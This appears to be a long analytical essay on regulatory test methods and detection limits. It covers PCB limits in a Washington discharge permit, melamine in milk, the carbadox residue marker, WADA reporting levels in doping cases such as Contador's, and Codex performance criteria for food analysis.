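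González's dissent overstates the problem when it says that violations at more than 2,900 times the legal limit "can, do, and will continue to occur". Method 608 can quantify PCBs at 0.5 µg/L and above, so the violations it misses are mostly below 2,900 times the limit. A clean result leaves the plant's PCB concentration unknown within a range, but doesn't show that it is near the top of that range.

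On the remedy, though, González has the stronger argument, because background contamination matters much more at low concentrations than at high ones. Suppose containers and air add 0.0003 µg/L to every sample. Water with no PCBs would then read 0.0003 µg/L and appear to violate a limit of 0.00017 µg/L, and a fine based on that reading would be indefensible. But a discharge containing 0.05 µg/L would read 0.0503 µg/L, and background would account for only 0.6% of that. The discharge would be almost 300 times the criterion, yet Method 608 would not detect the PCBs in it.

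Ecology could have kept the limit at 0.00017 µg/L and taken enforcement action only when a sensitive test gave a reading well above the background. With the invented figures, an action level of ten times the background would be 0.003 µg/L, about 18 times the criterion. That is still too high to guarantee safe fish, but far better than 2,900 times. Ecology would have had to run blanks with each batch to measure the background, and it would still have needed EPA's approval. The majority compared the two tests at the same limit, which made Method 608 look more attractive than it was.

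### A more sensitive test for everything except enforcement

Ecology found other uses for the sensitive tests. In 2018 it added a section on PCB testing to the manual that guides its permit writers. Legal Newsline's *Companies can’t fight Washington’s PCB rule in court* reports that the section added two highly sensitive tests, Methods 8082A and 1668C, to the one that EPA had approved.

According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's alert *Washington Supreme Court Affirms Ecology’s Authority to Bypass Rulemaking* (2022), permit writers use PCB data to decide whether a discharge could contribute to a violation of a water quality standard and, if so, to calculate a limit for it. For permit applications and compliance checks, Ecology accepted only Method 608.3, the successor to Method 608.

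The Northwest Pulp & Paper Association and two other business groups sued. They argued that the manual effectively required the expensive tests, so Ecology should have adopted it through formal rulemaking with public comment. This was the fair notice argument again, this time from companies that expected to pay for the tests and face tighter limits as a result. A state appeals court and then the Washington Supreme Court ruled against them, the latter in *Northwest Pulp & Paper Association v. Department of Ecology* (2022). The Spokesman-Review reports that all nine justices agreed the manual was not a rule, because permit writers could use the more demanding test but did not have to.

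The legal reasoning is coherent, but the companies had a point about practice. Beveridge & Diamond say that Ecology consistently relied on the manual to require unapproved tests during the case. If permit writers nearly always use their discretion the same way, companies will experience it as a requirement.

Using different tests for different purposes is still a reasonable response to an insensitive designated method. Ecology can use the sensitive test to trace PCBs to their source and the designated one as evidence for penalties. It can then act on a discharge that Method 608.3 would miss, for example by giving the plant a limit and requiring treatment. However, the plant then uses the less sensitive test to show compliance. Ecology might set a limit because Method 1668C found 0.05 µg/L, then receive years of reports with no PCBs detected, whether or not the plant had fixed the problem.

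### EPA's proposed replacement for the old PCB tests

EPA has since acknowledged that Method 608 had problems beyond its sensitivity. Manufacturers sold PCBs as mixtures, most of them under the trade name Aroclor, and Method 608 tests for seven of these mixtures. An analyst compares the pattern of signals from the sample with the pattern from each mixture. This works best if the sample contains a fresh commercial product. After decades in soil and water, some congeners have broken down or moved elsewhere, which changes the pattern. Other PCBs never came from those mixtures. According to EPA's *PCB Congeners by Low-Resolution GC-MS*, the test is therefore likely to underestimate contamination or miss it.

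In the terms used for the invented drink, the test fails on recovery as well as sensitivity. A less noisy instrument would lower the test's LOD, but the test would still check for the wrong patterns.

The validation history of Method 608 also counts against the Washington majority's view that it was the reliable test. EPA now reports that when laboratories jointly tested the method in the late 1970s, the organisers rejected roughly 20% of the Aroclor data for poor accuracy, and laboratories sometimes detected no PCBs in samples to which they had just been added. Method 608 was the best test available in 1978, but its place on the list was weaker evidence of quality than the court assumed, because it showed only that the method had been through an approval process decades earlier.

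In January 2025 EPA proposed to withdraw the seven Aroclor mixtures and the tests listed for them from Part 136, and to list Method 1628 for PCBs instead. The new test detects all 209 congeners. EPA designed it to be more sensitive than Method 608.3, but not so sensitive that background contamination would interfere, which suggests that Ecology's worry about Method 1668C was legitimate. Twelve laboratories helped validate the new test on wastewater, sediment, sewage solids and fish. Most full-service laboratories already have the equipment it needs, whereas many lack the high-resolution instruments that EPA's older congener test requires.

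A listing would narrow the gap between the test and the health criterion but might not close it, because EPA deliberately gave up some sensitivity. To calculate the total, laboratories would add up the congeners they detect and count the rest as zero. EPA explains that otherwise even a blank would produce a positive total. The EU's upper bound concept for dioxins instead counts undetected compounds at the limit of quantification (LOQ). With 209 compounds, the two conventions could give very different totals for the same water, so the measurement clause has to specify one.

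EPA does not appear to have finalised the change. Its *Methods Update Rules* page, last updated on 25 February 2026, still listed it as a proposal, nearly a year after the comment period closed on 24 March 2025. A final rule would reach plants only as their existing permits expired. Permits usually last up to five years, so EPA expects a gradual phase-out of the Aroclor tests.

States may not have to wait for nationwide approval of Method 1628, because EPA said in 2024 that they could choose to put it in permits before then. That gives them more discretion than Ecology believed it had in 2014, when it dropped Method 8082A because the test was not on the list.

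### Nitrogen as a measure of milk protein

Method 608 missed PCBs because of chemistry and age, while the nitrogen test for milk failed because suppliers learned to manipulate it with melamine.

The Kjeldahl test dates from the 1880s. A laboratory boils the milk in strong acid to turn its nitrogen into ammonium, then measures the ammonium. Milk protein is a little under 16% nitrogen, so the laboratory multiplies the nitrogen by 6.38 to estimate the protein. This works well for unadulterated milk because nearly all the nitrogen is in protein. About 5% is in urea and other small molecules, which makes the estimate slightly high.

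Melamine is about 67% nitrogen, so each gram counts as 4.25 grams of protein (0.667 × 6.38 = 4.25). Suppose a trader has milk with 3.2 g of protein per 100 g, and adds one litre of water to every four litres of milk. The protein falls to about 2.56 g. If the dairy requires 2.95 g, the trader is 0.39 g short, and 0.09 g of melamine will make up the difference. The trader then has a quarter more milk to sell, and it passes the dairy's test.

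Melamine can form stones in the kidneys, and babies who lived on contaminated formula took in a lot of it. In the 2008 scandal, about 300,000 babies became ill and six died, according to the Chinese authorities.

There had been a warning in 2007, when pet food made with Chinese wheat gluten killed cats and dogs in the United States and investigators found melamine in the gluten. The likely motive was the same, because buyers also judged gluten's protein content by its nitrogen. Anyone who looked for other foods tested this way would quickly have thought of milk.

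Laboratories also had a better measure. They can add an acid that makes the protein clump together, filter out the protein and measure only its nitrogen. Melamine stays in the liquid, so it isn't counted. The federal system that sets minimum milk prices in much of the United States had switched to this "true protein" measure in 2000, for reasons unrelated to melamine.

After the scandal, Chinese regulators set limits for melamine itself, but a trader could still look for another cheap substance rich in nitrogen. Measuring true protein removes the reward for adding a whole class of such substances, though it takes more work. A dairy could run the ordinary nitrogen test on every delivery and the true protein test on a random few.

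The adulterated milk would also have passed a more precise nitrogen test. The existing test's long record of good results was not much reassurance either, because most of it came from unadulterated milk.

### Carbadox and the wrong residue

Carbadox is an antibacterial drug that American farmers give to pigs to control dysentery and speed up growth. It causes cancer in laboratory animals, as do some of the compounds it turns into in the pig's body. American law generally prohibits such drugs in farm animals, but makes an exception if a test approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds no residue of the drug in the meat. The designated method is therefore a legal condition for keeping the drug on the market as well as a way to check compliance.

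FDA interprets "no residue" as an amount too small to raise a person's lifetime risk of cancer by more than one in a million. The approved test measured the carcinogenic residues indirectly, through quinoxaline-2-carboxylic acid (QCA), a breakdown product that remains in the liver longer than they do and is easier to find. The limit for QCA was 30 parts per billion.

Such a marker can work well if it keeps a known relationship to the substance of concern. If a liver always contained ten times as much QCA as carcinogenic residue, a reading of 30 parts per billion of QCA would mean 3 parts per billion of carcinogenic residue, which FDA could compare with the safe level. FDA concluded that nobody had established such a relationship for carbadox. A liver with 20 parts per billion of QCA passed the test, but FDA could not tell from the result whether the carcinogenic residue was above or below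 the safe level.

For that reason FDA revoked its approval of the test in November 2023. At the same time it proposed to withdraw approval of carbadox, because the legal exception no longer applied without an approved test. The manufacturer, Phibro Animal Health, disputes FDA's conclusions and maintains that the drug is safe if farmers stop using it 42 days before slaughter. Phibro was still selling carbadox in 2025, and the proposed withdrawal was unresolved.

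FDA's loss of confidence in the marker, QCA, had little effect on pork producers for at least the first two years. But because FDA revoked the test, the company now has to defend the drug without it. While the test was approved, a low QCA reading counted as proof that the meat contained no residue, whatever the evidence about the carcinogens.

### Recognising a designated method that is failing

The clearest sign is a test whose LOQ is above the limit it is supposed to enforce, which anyone can check by comparing the two numbers. In the Seattle permit, the LOQ was 2,900 times the limit, but even an LOQ twice the limit would leave some violations unquantified. A related check is to imagine changing the limit. If the board could make the PCB limit 52 times stricter without affecting the verdict on most samples, then the choice of test, much more than the limit, determined what counted as a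 violation.

The test officials use for their own work can also indicate which one they trust, since they will usually pay for a test they trust when they need to know the answer. Ecology wanted Method 8082A when it first wrote the permit, and it recommended sensitive tests to its permit writers while accepting Method 608.3 for compliance. There may be good reasons, including cost, not to impose the same test on dischargers, but the agency should be able to state them.

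Neither check would have caught the problem with milk or carbadox, because laboratories could measure nitrogen and QCA well. When a test measures a stand-in, the regulator has to ask what else could change the reading. In milk, any cheap nitrogen-rich compound could raise it, and traders had a financial motive to find one. For carbadox, the regulator needed evidence that QCA and the carcinogens rose and fell together. The best way to find such problems early is to run a second test, based on a different principle, on a small random share of samples. If the results start to diverge, something has changed, even if every sample still passes the official test.

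Designated methods still have advantages. Method 608 did detect large discharges, which matter most for a prosecution, and contamination from the sample bottle is unlikely to explain a reading of several micrograms per litre. Enforcement can also work under a designated test. After Ecology cited Seattle Iron and Metals for breaking limits in its 2007 permit, the company improved its treatment system. Because every plant uses the same procedure, Ecology can also compare results between plants and from year to year.

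Part 136 seems to work well for metals. EPA lists several tests for most of them, some much more sensitive than others, and the 2014 rule steers dischargers towards tests sensitive enough to measure at their permit limits. EPA now proposes to remove old colour-based tests for 12 metals, and the body that accredits many American environmental laboratories knows of none still accredited to run them. Laboratories had already switched to better tests for these metals, but Part 136 listed no better test for PCBs.

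A designated method works well when the limit is well above the method's LOQ, the substance's form does not change much, and the regulated party cannot easily manipulate the reading. If one of these conditions is not met but the regulator has to keep the test for now, the regulator can at least report the results accurately. A laboratory that finds no PCBs with Method 608 should record "less than 0.25 µg/L" next to the criterion of 0.00017 µg/L. It should not record "complies", because a concentration below 0.25 µg/L could still exceed the criterion.

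## Relying on the most sensitive method available: traces in doping control

The Seattle permit accepted a test that missed most violations. Anti-doping rules create the opposite problem for athletes because, for most substances, they neither name a test nor set a limit. An athlete can therefore lose a title over an amount that another laboratory would have missed.

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) publishes a Prohibited List of substances and the World Anti-Doping Code, which governs most international sport. When a laboratory identifies a listed substance in an athlete's urine or blood, it normally reports an adverse analytical finding. Duffy, Henderson and O'Brien (2023) explain in *The regulation of threshold levels for prohibited substances* that any reported quantity counts as a violation, with few exceptions. Liability is strict, so the authorities don't have to show that the athlete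 took the substance deliberately or gained anything from it. Intent and fault still affect the length of the ban.

Where WADA has set no limit, the laboratory's limit of detection (LOD) acts as one, as it does for prohibited substances in food. Suppose two cyclists each have 50 picograms per millilitre (pg/mL) of a banned drug in their urine. One sample goes to a laboratory with an LOD of 500 pg/mL and the other to a laboratory with an LOD of 5 pg/mL. Only the second laboratory detects the drug, so only the second cyclist faces a ban, although both laboratories have followed the rules.

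This design makes more sense in sport than it would in food law, where the harm from a contaminant such as lead in juice increases with the amount. A drug in an athlete's urine is mainly evidence of something the athlete did earlier, when the concentration may have been much higher. A tiny trace can therefore come from a large dose taken weeks before. It can also come from a contaminated steak, and testers often can't distinguish the two by concentration alone.

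### What laboratories must be able to detect

WADA sets a minimum required performance level (MRPL), the concentration of a substance that every accredited laboratory must be able to detect. It published the first list of MRPLs in 2004 to establish what it called a "minimum routine detection capability". Without a minimum, athletes who doped would have a better chance of escaping detection at events that used a less sensitive laboratory. The levels vary widely by substance. In one edition of the list, they were 100 ng/mL for beta blockers, 50 for most narcotics, 2 for fentanyl and 1 for synthetic drugs that mimic cannabis.

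The 2004 document let laboratories report findings below the MRPL, so an athlete with 3 ng/mL of a narcotic could not treat the 50 ng/mL figure as an allowance. The MRPL guaranteed that every laboratory would catch an athlete at 50 ng/mL, but whether an athlete at 3 ng/mL was caught depended on the equipment and skill of the laboratory that happened to receive the sample.

Some variation also comes from decisions by the people who run laboratories. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, the German biathlete Evi Sachenbacher-Stehle tested positive for a tiny amount of the stimulant methylhexanamine. Grigory Rodchenkov, who ran the Sochi laboratory, later admitted in a book that he would not normally have pursued a case at such a low level. He said the laboratory needed some positive results, partly because it was covering up doping by Russian athletes. Rodchenkov had helped to run that cover-up,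 so his account needs some caution, but a rule without a clear limit does leave room for this kind of choice.

Viret, Saugy and Botrè (2023) observe in *Creating equality through differentiation in doping control* that debates about doping rules usually concern what to prohibit and how to punish it, and much less often whether detection treats athletes equally. The MRPL deals with part of that problem by setting a minimum detection capability for laboratories, but it does not address differences among the laboratories that meet it.

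### The Contador case

On 21 July 2010, a rest day near the end of the Tour de France, officials in Pau took a urine sample from the Spanish cyclist Alberto Contador, who went on to win the race. The accredited laboratory in Cologne found clenbuterol at 50 pg/mL, according to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2011/A/2384 UCI v. Alberto Contador Velasco & RFEC*. Clenbuterol opens the airways and can also build muscle and burn fat. WADA bans it both in and out of competition.

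The MRPL for clenbuterol was then 2 ng/mL, or 2,000 pg/mL, so Contador's reading was one-fortieth of the concentration a laboratory had to be able to detect. The Cologne laboratory was unusually good at detecting the drug. If his sample had gone to one that only just met the minimum, he would almost certainly have kept his title.

WADA asked the Cologne laboratory to reanalyse three later urine samples. They contained 16 pg/mL on 22 July, 7 on 24 July and 17 on 25 July, and a blood sample from the morning of 21 July contained about 1 pg/mL. His samples from before 21 July contained none. The rise from 7 to 17 could have occurred without a second dose, because urine becomes more concentrated when a person drinks less.

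Contador blamed contaminated meat. He said he had eaten steak that a friend brought from Spain, and by the time he learned of the finding, on 24 August, nobody could test it. WADA and the cycling federation UCI suspected a blood transfusion, which might explain why a small amount of clenbuterol appeared suddenly after clean tests. An athlete can take a drug in the off-season, have blood drawn and put the blood back during a race to carry more oxygen. Any clenbuterol left in the stored blood would return with it.

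The Spanish cycling federation's disciplinary committee heard the case first. In January 2011 its examining judge accepted that Contador had not been significantly at fault and proposed a one-year ban, which Contador refused. The committee acquitted him in February. It considered contaminated meat the most probable source, partly because his earlier tests were clean and the amount was too small to improve his performance. It also noted that European authorities test only a small share of cattle, so their reassuring reports did not establish whether this meat was clean. The committee thought that athletes could not be expected to stop eating meat and that Contador could not prove what had been in a steak that no longer existed.

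The UCI and WADA appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which settles most international sporting disputes. Its three arbitrators overturned the acquittal in February 2012. The presence of clenbuterol was enough for a violation, so the parties argued about the penalty. To have it reduced, Contador had to show that his explanation of how the drug entered his body was more likely than not to be true.

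The arbitrators decided that Contador had not shown that the clenbuterol came from contaminated meat. Spain had no known problem with clenbuterol in meat, and they knew of no other athlete who had tested positive after eating Spanish meat. They considered a transfusion possible, but just as unlikely as contaminated meat. They thought the most likely source was a contaminated food supplement, which did not help Contador because his defence rested on the meat. They banned him for two years, with credit for time already served, and took away his 2010 Tour title and his later results, including his victory in the 2011 Giro d'Italia.

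The court thought Contador had most likely ingested the substance by accident, but he still received the standard ban. The arbitrators applied the rules coherently, but the rules were harsh at a concentration of 50 pg/mL. Once the Cologne laboratory had found the trace, Contador needed evidence about a meal or a supplement, and such evidence rarely survives for a month.

### Why a trace may matter

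The body removes most drugs gradually, so a more sensitive test can catch athletes longer after a dose. Suppose the concentration in an athlete's urine starts at 2,000 pg/mL and halves every day and a half. It would reach 50 pg/mL after about eight days, because a 40-fold fall takes 5.3 halvings. A laboratory that can detect 50 pg/mL therefore has about eight more days to catch this athlete than one that cannot detect less than 2,000.

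These extra days matter because athletes who know how long a drug stays detectable can stop in time to test clean on race day while keeping the muscle they gained. If a rule ignored everything below 2,000 pg/mL, they could work out when to stop. Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that athletes might also take very small doses regularly, to get some benefit without ever producing a high reading. Authorities can keep samples for up to ten years and test them again with better methods. In 2020, the Australian swimmer Brenton Rickard learned that one of his stored samples had been retested in this way.

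There is also no agreed level at which many of these drugs start to work. Researchers can't ethically give athletes banned and possibly dangerous drugs in randomised trials, so tribunal experts must rely on assumptions about what a given amount does to a given athlete. This makes it hard to choose a safe limit, but it is also a reason for caution about inferring cheating from a trace.

The argument that a small amount could not have improved performance is therefore weaker than it sounds, because an athlete tested at the end of an effective course could have just as little in his urine. The Spanish committee was right that the 50 pg/mL in Contador's urine could not have improved his performance. But it was his clean samples from just before 21 July that supported his case, because traces of a recent course would have shown up in those too. That left a new exposure, and his accusers needed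 the more elaborate theory of a transfusion to argue that it was deliberate.

### Traces that come from somewhere else

Some prohibited substances are common enough in ordinary life that a careful athlete may absorb them. Farmers in China and Mexico, among other countries, have illegally given clenbuterol to animals to make the meat leaner, and visitors who eat the meat can absorb the drug. *Prevalence of adulteration in dietary supplements* reports that after some athletes returned from China with low amounts of clenbuterol in their urine, researchers tested 28 volunteers who had made similar trips and found the drug in 22 of them.

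*Dietary Supplement and Food Contaminations and Their Implications for Doping Controls* describes an experiment in which healthy volunteers ate meat from calves treated with clenbuterol for around 40 days. Some of them had up to 850 pg/mL of the drug in their urine, 17 times Contador's reading. A laboratory with a detection limit of 2,000 pg/mL would have found no clenbuterol in any of them. Modern methods can detect a few pg/mL, so eating contaminated meat can now end an athlete's career even when the resulting traces would once have been undetectable.

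The same experiment shows that a low reading does not prove innocence. If contaminated meat can produce readings from a few pg/mL to 850 pg/mL, these overlap with the readings of an athlete who deliberately took clenbuterol a week earlier, so no single threshold separates the two groups. Raising the reporting level protects more people who ate contaminated meat, but it also misses more people who took the drug.

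Medicines and supplements cause similar problems. Duffy and colleagues note that anti-doping laboratories can sometimes measure contamination more precisely than manufacturers do. An athlete who checks every ingredient on a label may still take a pill that contains traces of something else made in the same factory.

People may even pass drugs on by touch. For a German television documentary in 2021, researchers touched 12 men with a small dose of an anabolic steroid mixed with a substance that helped it through the skin. All 12 later tested positive, some within an hour, and one was still positive after 15 days. The film was about sabotage, and the researchers chose a mixture that would be absorbed, so the results do not show that ordinary handshakes often cause positive tests. When Duffy and colleagues wrote, the lead researcher had not yet published the results in a scientific journal.

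The Australian swimmer Shayna Jack was in roughly this position. In June 2019 a laboratory found Ligandrol, an experimental muscle-building drug, in her sample from a training camp. An expert called the amount "pharmacologically irrelevant". Jack denied taking the drug and spent a lot of money looking for its source, possibly a gym, a pool or a hotel, but never found it. She paid 6,000 Australian dollars for a hair test, which showed no long-term use but could not exclude a single dose.

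Because Jack could not show how the drug had entered her body, she couldn't argue that she was without fault. She persuaded the Court of Arbitration for Sport that she had not taken it intentionally, which cut her ban from four years to two, but she still missed the Tokyo Olympics. Her case is harder to assess than Contador's because a breakdown product of Ligandrol stays detectable for up to 21 days, so the low reading fitted a recent accidental trace and the end of a deliberate course almost equally well. The hair test is evidence against a long course, but it is not conclusive.

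### The move towards reporting levels

WADA has always kept the rule that any amount counts, but it has added exceptions, beginning with advice to laboratories in the footnotes of the MRPL document. The main steps were as follows.

| Year | Change | Effect on a small finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | First MRPL document | Laboratories may report it, even below the MRPL |
| 2009 | Advice against reporting below 10% of the MRPL | Covers drugs banned only in competition |
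| 2013 | The 10% becomes 50% | Largely the same group of drugs |
| 2019 | Special rule for clenbuterol below 5 ng/mL | May lead to an investigation before any case |
| 2022 | Formal minimum reporting levels | Laboratories don't report a listed substance below its level |
| 2026 | Minimum reporting level for clomifene | Applies to the drug itself, not its breakdown products |

The 2009 advice covered traces of drugs that athletes may take outside competition. A runner can legally take certain stimulants on Tuesday and still have a trace in her urine at a race on Saturday. Counting that trace would in effect punish her for legal use. For a drug with an MRPL of 50 ng/mL, laboratories would ignore findings below 5 ng/mL under the 2009 advice and below 25 ng/mL from 2013. Laboratories following the 2009 advice were to report no findings below the MRPL for glucocorticoids, a group of anti-inflammatory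 drugs, so this minimum standard for laboratories also protected athletes who had used those drugs legally.

This advice did not help Contador because clenbuterol was banned at all times. If the advice had covered clenbuterol, laboratories would have ignored any concentration below 200 pg/mL, a tenth of the MRPL, and the Cologne laboratory would not have reported the 50 pg/mL in his sample.

An MRPL reflects what WADA can expect of its laboratories. Because the reporting level was tied to it, halving an MRPL when instruments improved would also have halved the reporting level, even though the drug's effects and the risk of contamination had not changed. The 2022 document gave the two numbers separate names and let WADA set them for separate reasons. It gives a minimum reporting level for more than 30 substances and some whole classes. LawInSport's *WADA releases four laboratory technical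 documents for 2022* records that all accredited laboratories had to apply the document by 1 January 2022.

WADA chose such a number well for six diuretics. Diuretics make people produce more urine, which can dilute other drugs and hide them, but they also turn up as contaminants in ordinary medicines. WADA wanted a level above what a contaminated pill would produce and below what would hide another drug. It chose 20 ng/mL, explaining that a diuretic at or below that concentration would not be effective as a mask. This works because there is a gap between the two concentrations. The reason for the number also does not depend on the laboratory's sensitivity.

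Other reporting levels are cruder. Nair, Hanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Minimum Reporting Limits to Determine In-Competition Use of Stimulants*, point out that most stimulants share one level although people take them in very different doses. Like the European limit for pesticides in drinking water, a single level is simple to administer but doesn't account for differences between substances. It may miss race-day use of a strong stimulant taken in small doses, yet catch legal use of a weaker one several days earlier.

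WADA chose a different approach for clenbuterol because contaminated meat and deliberate use can produce the same reading. *Dietary Supplement and Food Contaminations and Their Implications for Doping Controls* explains that, since 2019, a finding below 5 ng/mL can be reported as atypical. The anti-doping organisation then investigates where the athlete has been and what the athlete has eaten before deciding whether to bring a case.

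Contador's 50 pg/mL is a hundredth of that level. Today the laboratory would probably report it as atypical, and he would not face an automatic suspension while officials investigated. His clean samples from the days before would support a single accidental exposure. The Spanish origin of the meat would still count against him, since the rule was a response to contamination in countries such as China and Mexico. The UCI and WADA also investigated for more than two months in 2010 and decided to proceed. The rule would improve his chance of keeping his title but would not guarantee it.

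The 5 ng/mL figure is also 2.5 times the MRPL that applied in 2010, so any laboratory that met that minimum would detect every concentration that now leads straight to a case. Below 5 ng/mL, a sensitive laboratory can still trigger an investigation that a less sensitive one would not, but its sensitivity no longer decides on its own whether the athlete is guilty. The International Olympic Committee had already applied similar reasoning when it retested samples from the 2008 Beijing Games and found low levels of clenbuterol in a few. It brought no cases because it thought it unfair to ask athletes to prove eight years later that they had eaten contaminated meat.

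Clomifene, the latest addition, is a fertility drug that some athletes use to raise their testosterone. It can also make hens lay more eggs, so athletes may absorb it from eggs or poultry. WADA (2025) announced a minimum reporting level from 1 January 2026, which applies only to clomifene itself, not to the compounds the body turns it into. Ten days after taking a single 50 mg dose, four volunteers still had clomifene in their urine, at under 5 ng/mL. A reporting level high enough to clear every athlete who absorbed the drug from food might therefore also clear some who took it deliberately.

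Dishonest athletes can try to exploit reporting levels by taking a useful dose that stays below them. Duffy and colleagues propose that laboratories report findings below a level as atypical, so that anti-doping organisations can test those athletes more often. This is more proportionate than a ban, but it would bring back some of the inequality the levels were meant to remove. Sensitive laboratories would report many more atypical findings than others, and under the proposal these would stay on the athlete's record. It would be fairer to limit such reports to concentrations that every accredited laboratory can detect.

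### Decision limits and the bar on challenges

A smaller group of substances has had numerical limits all along. WADA allows some asthma medicines in limited doses, for example, so it needs a number that separates permitted use from excessive use. For these threshold substances, the laboratory must measure the concentration precisely and compare it with a decision limit:

decision limit = threshold + guard band

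The threshold is the highest concentration WADA permits. The guard band allows for measurement error, and WADA sets it so that a laboratory can be at least 95% confident that a reading above the decision limit comes from a sample above the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 1,000 ng/mL and repeated measurements of the same sample scatter around its true value with a standard deviation of 100. A guard band of 1.645 standard deviations gives a decision limit of 1,164.5. An athlete whose true concentration is exactly 1,000 will test above that limit about one time in 20. But the guard band also lets an athlete at 1,100, who is over the threshold, escape about three times in four.

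EU food inspectors also allow for measurement error, but they use the uncertainty that the laboratory reports with its result. WADA publishes one decision limit for each substance, so the same reading leads to the same verdict in every laboratory. In 2022, its main document on decision limits listed eight threshold substances, including the asthma medicines salbutamol and formoterol.

Laboratories handle minimum reporting levels less precisely. They estimate the concentration by comparing the athlete's sample with a reference sample that contains 120% of the level. For a diuretic with a level of 20 ng/mL, the reference sample contains 24 ng/mL, and the laboratory reports an adverse finding only if the athlete's sample gives the stronger signal. The extra 20% works roughly like a guard band.

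Changing a threshold can affect a verdict far more than introducing a new instrument. In 2013 WADA raised the threshold for carboxy-THC, a breakdown product of cannabis, from 15 to 150 ng/mL. An athlete with a reading of 100 ng/mL would have exceeded the limit in 2012 but not a year later. Duffy and colleagues complain that WADA has explained few such changes. They also could not find out why WADA treats salbutamol and formoterol as threshold substances but gives salmeterol, another asthma medicine, only a reporting level.

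This matters more because the Code bars athletes from arguing that a substance should have had a reporting level, or that WADA set the level too low. Athletes also can't defend themselves by arguing that the laboratory only estimated the concentration and the true value might be below the level.

WADA has a reasonable case for barring challenges to its levels. If athletes could dispute the level in every hearing, tribunals would reach different conclusions about the same drug, and athletes with money for experts would do better than those without. American dischargers can't reopen EPA's list of approved tests in each penalty case either. But EPA takes comments before it changes the list, whereas WADA has often changed its levels without giving a reason. WADA explains its decisions much better in its recent technical letters, including the one on diuretics. An agency should at least have to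 justify a level before it takes effect if nobody may contest it at a hearing.

Duffy and colleagues want WADA to review every substance on the Prohibited List, decide whether each needs a level, and update the levels at least once a year. They also argue that authorities should hold off prosecuting low findings while WADA is considering a new level. The review would be expensive because it requires research into how each drug spreads and what amounts accidental exposure can produce. WADA could start with widely sold oral drugs, for which accidental exposure is most plausible.

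WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) is due to replace the 2021 edition in January 2027. While drafting it, WADA consulted on extending the lighter penalties for contaminated products to other sources of contamination, including food and contact with another person. This change would help athletes who can trace a positive test to a meal, but it would do little for someone like Jack, who never found the source. A minimum reporting level above her reading would have spared her the search.

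## Fixing performance requirements instead of a method

WADA's minimum required performance level (MRPL) is a simple performance requirement, since laboratories have to reach it but may choose how. It did not make verdicts equal across laboratories, because it covered only one property of the test and most drugs had no accompanying limit for athletes. Food and water laws go further by setting requirements for several properties of a test and tying them to the limit the test is used to enforce.

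The main attraction of performance requirements is that laboratories can adopt better tests without anybody amending the rule. Ecology needed EPA's agreement before it could put a better PCB test in the Seattle permit. Under performance criteria, the laboratory could have switched as soon as it showed that the new test met them.

### How Codex derives requirements from a limit

The Codex Alimentarius Commission calls this design the criteria approach. FAO's *Amendments to the Procedural Manual*, which added the approach to the Codex rulebook, lists the properties that a food standard should specify if it does not name a test. The table applies the main properties to lead in fruit juice at the former general limit of 0.05 mg/kg.

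| Property | What the test has to do | Requirement for lead in juice |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Work in the food concerned, over the relevant range | Must work in juice, above and below 0.05 mg/kg |
| LOD | Distinguish a small amount from none | 0.01 mg/kg or lower, a fifth of the limit |
| LOQ | Measure a small amount reliably | 0.02 mg/kg or lower, two fifths of the limit |
| Precision | Give similar results when repeated, and in different laboratories | Depends on the concentration |
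| Recovery | Extract and measure most of the lead | Depends on the concentration |
| Selectivity | Measure lead without interference from other substances | The same at any limit |

Because the LOD and LOQ are fractions of the limit, a stricter limit automatically requires a more sensitive test. Codex has since lowered the limit for most fruit juices to 0.03 mg/kg. A test for those juices therefore needs an LOQ of 0.012 mg/kg or lower, and some laboratories may need new equipment to reach it.

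The precision figures have to come from collaborative trials, in which several laboratories test portions of the same material. If there is no existing test to compare the results with, FAO suggests the Horwitz equation, which chemists use to predict how much laboratories will disagree:

relative standard deviation between laboratories (%) = 2 × C^(−0.15)

Here C is the concentration as a fraction of the sample's mass. The scatter doubles each time the concentration falls a hundredfold, from 4% at 10 g/kg to 8% at 100 mg/kg and 16% at 1 mg/kg. For lead at 0.05 mg/kg the equation gives 25%, though chemists usually assume a flat 22% at such low concentrations. At 22%, the standard deviation is 0.011 mg/kg, so competent laboratories testing a juice that contains exactly 0.05 mg/kg could report values from about 0.03 to 0.07 mg/kg.

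A committee can also start by proposing an existing method by name. The Codex methods committee then turns that method's trial results into criteria, which replace the name in the standard. This is convenient, but the criteria then describe what one method happened to achieve. If that method had an LOQ of 0.04 mg/kg, criteria copied from it would admit other methods that are just as poor at checking a limit of 0.05 mg/kg. Criteria derived from the limit avoid this problem because they start from the decision the laboratory has to support.

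### Quantities that the criteria cannot cover

Codex restricts the approach to its Type II and Type III methods, which measure something that exists independently of the test. A recovery requirement, for example, makes sense only if the sample contains a definite amount to recover. A powder's "loss on drying" is not such an amount, because it depends on the temperature and time the method specifies.

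A draft standard for omega-3 oils made by microbes limits their "moisture and volatile matter". At its 2026 session, the Codex methods committee had two tests for this, one that heats the oil to 103 °C and another that heats it to 130 °C. According to the food-standards specialist Christophe Leprêtre, the methods committee asked the committee responsible for the standard either to choose one test or to set a separate limit for each temperature. Performance criteria could not have settled the choice, because the two tests measure different quantities.

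A drawback of this restriction is that the criteria did not apply to the Kjeldahl nitrogen test, which Codex classes as Type I. A selectivity requirement would have disqualified the test as a measure of milk protein, because melamine interferes with it.

A dispute about quinoa shows that classification can also affect how easily a better test can replace an old one. Several Latin American countries want Codex to treat the current protein test for quinoa as Type I. The committee kept it as Type IV, the tentative category, in both 2025 and 2026, and Peru formally recorded its disagreement. Leprêtre explains that another protein test may soon cover quinoa, and that promoting the current one could make the current one harder to replace. Hungary has offered to organise the trials. The committee was right to wait, because a Type I method excludes all others for the same provision.

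### Recent decisions of the Codex methods committee

Codex prefers performance criteria to named methods where it can use criteria. National Law Review's *Codex Alimentarius* (2025) reports that the methods committee agreed on numerical criteria that year for testing nitrate and nitrite in ripened cheese and processed meat. The methods committee also asked the committee responsible for follow-up formula, which is for older babies, to consider criteria, noting that countries could then choose among the tests that meet them.

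The same session removed two tests from the examples of methods that meet the criteria for copper in milk fat. Where a standard relies on criteria, the named tests are only examples, so the committee can change them without changing the requirement. EPA has to go through formal rulemaking to change a test in Part 136.

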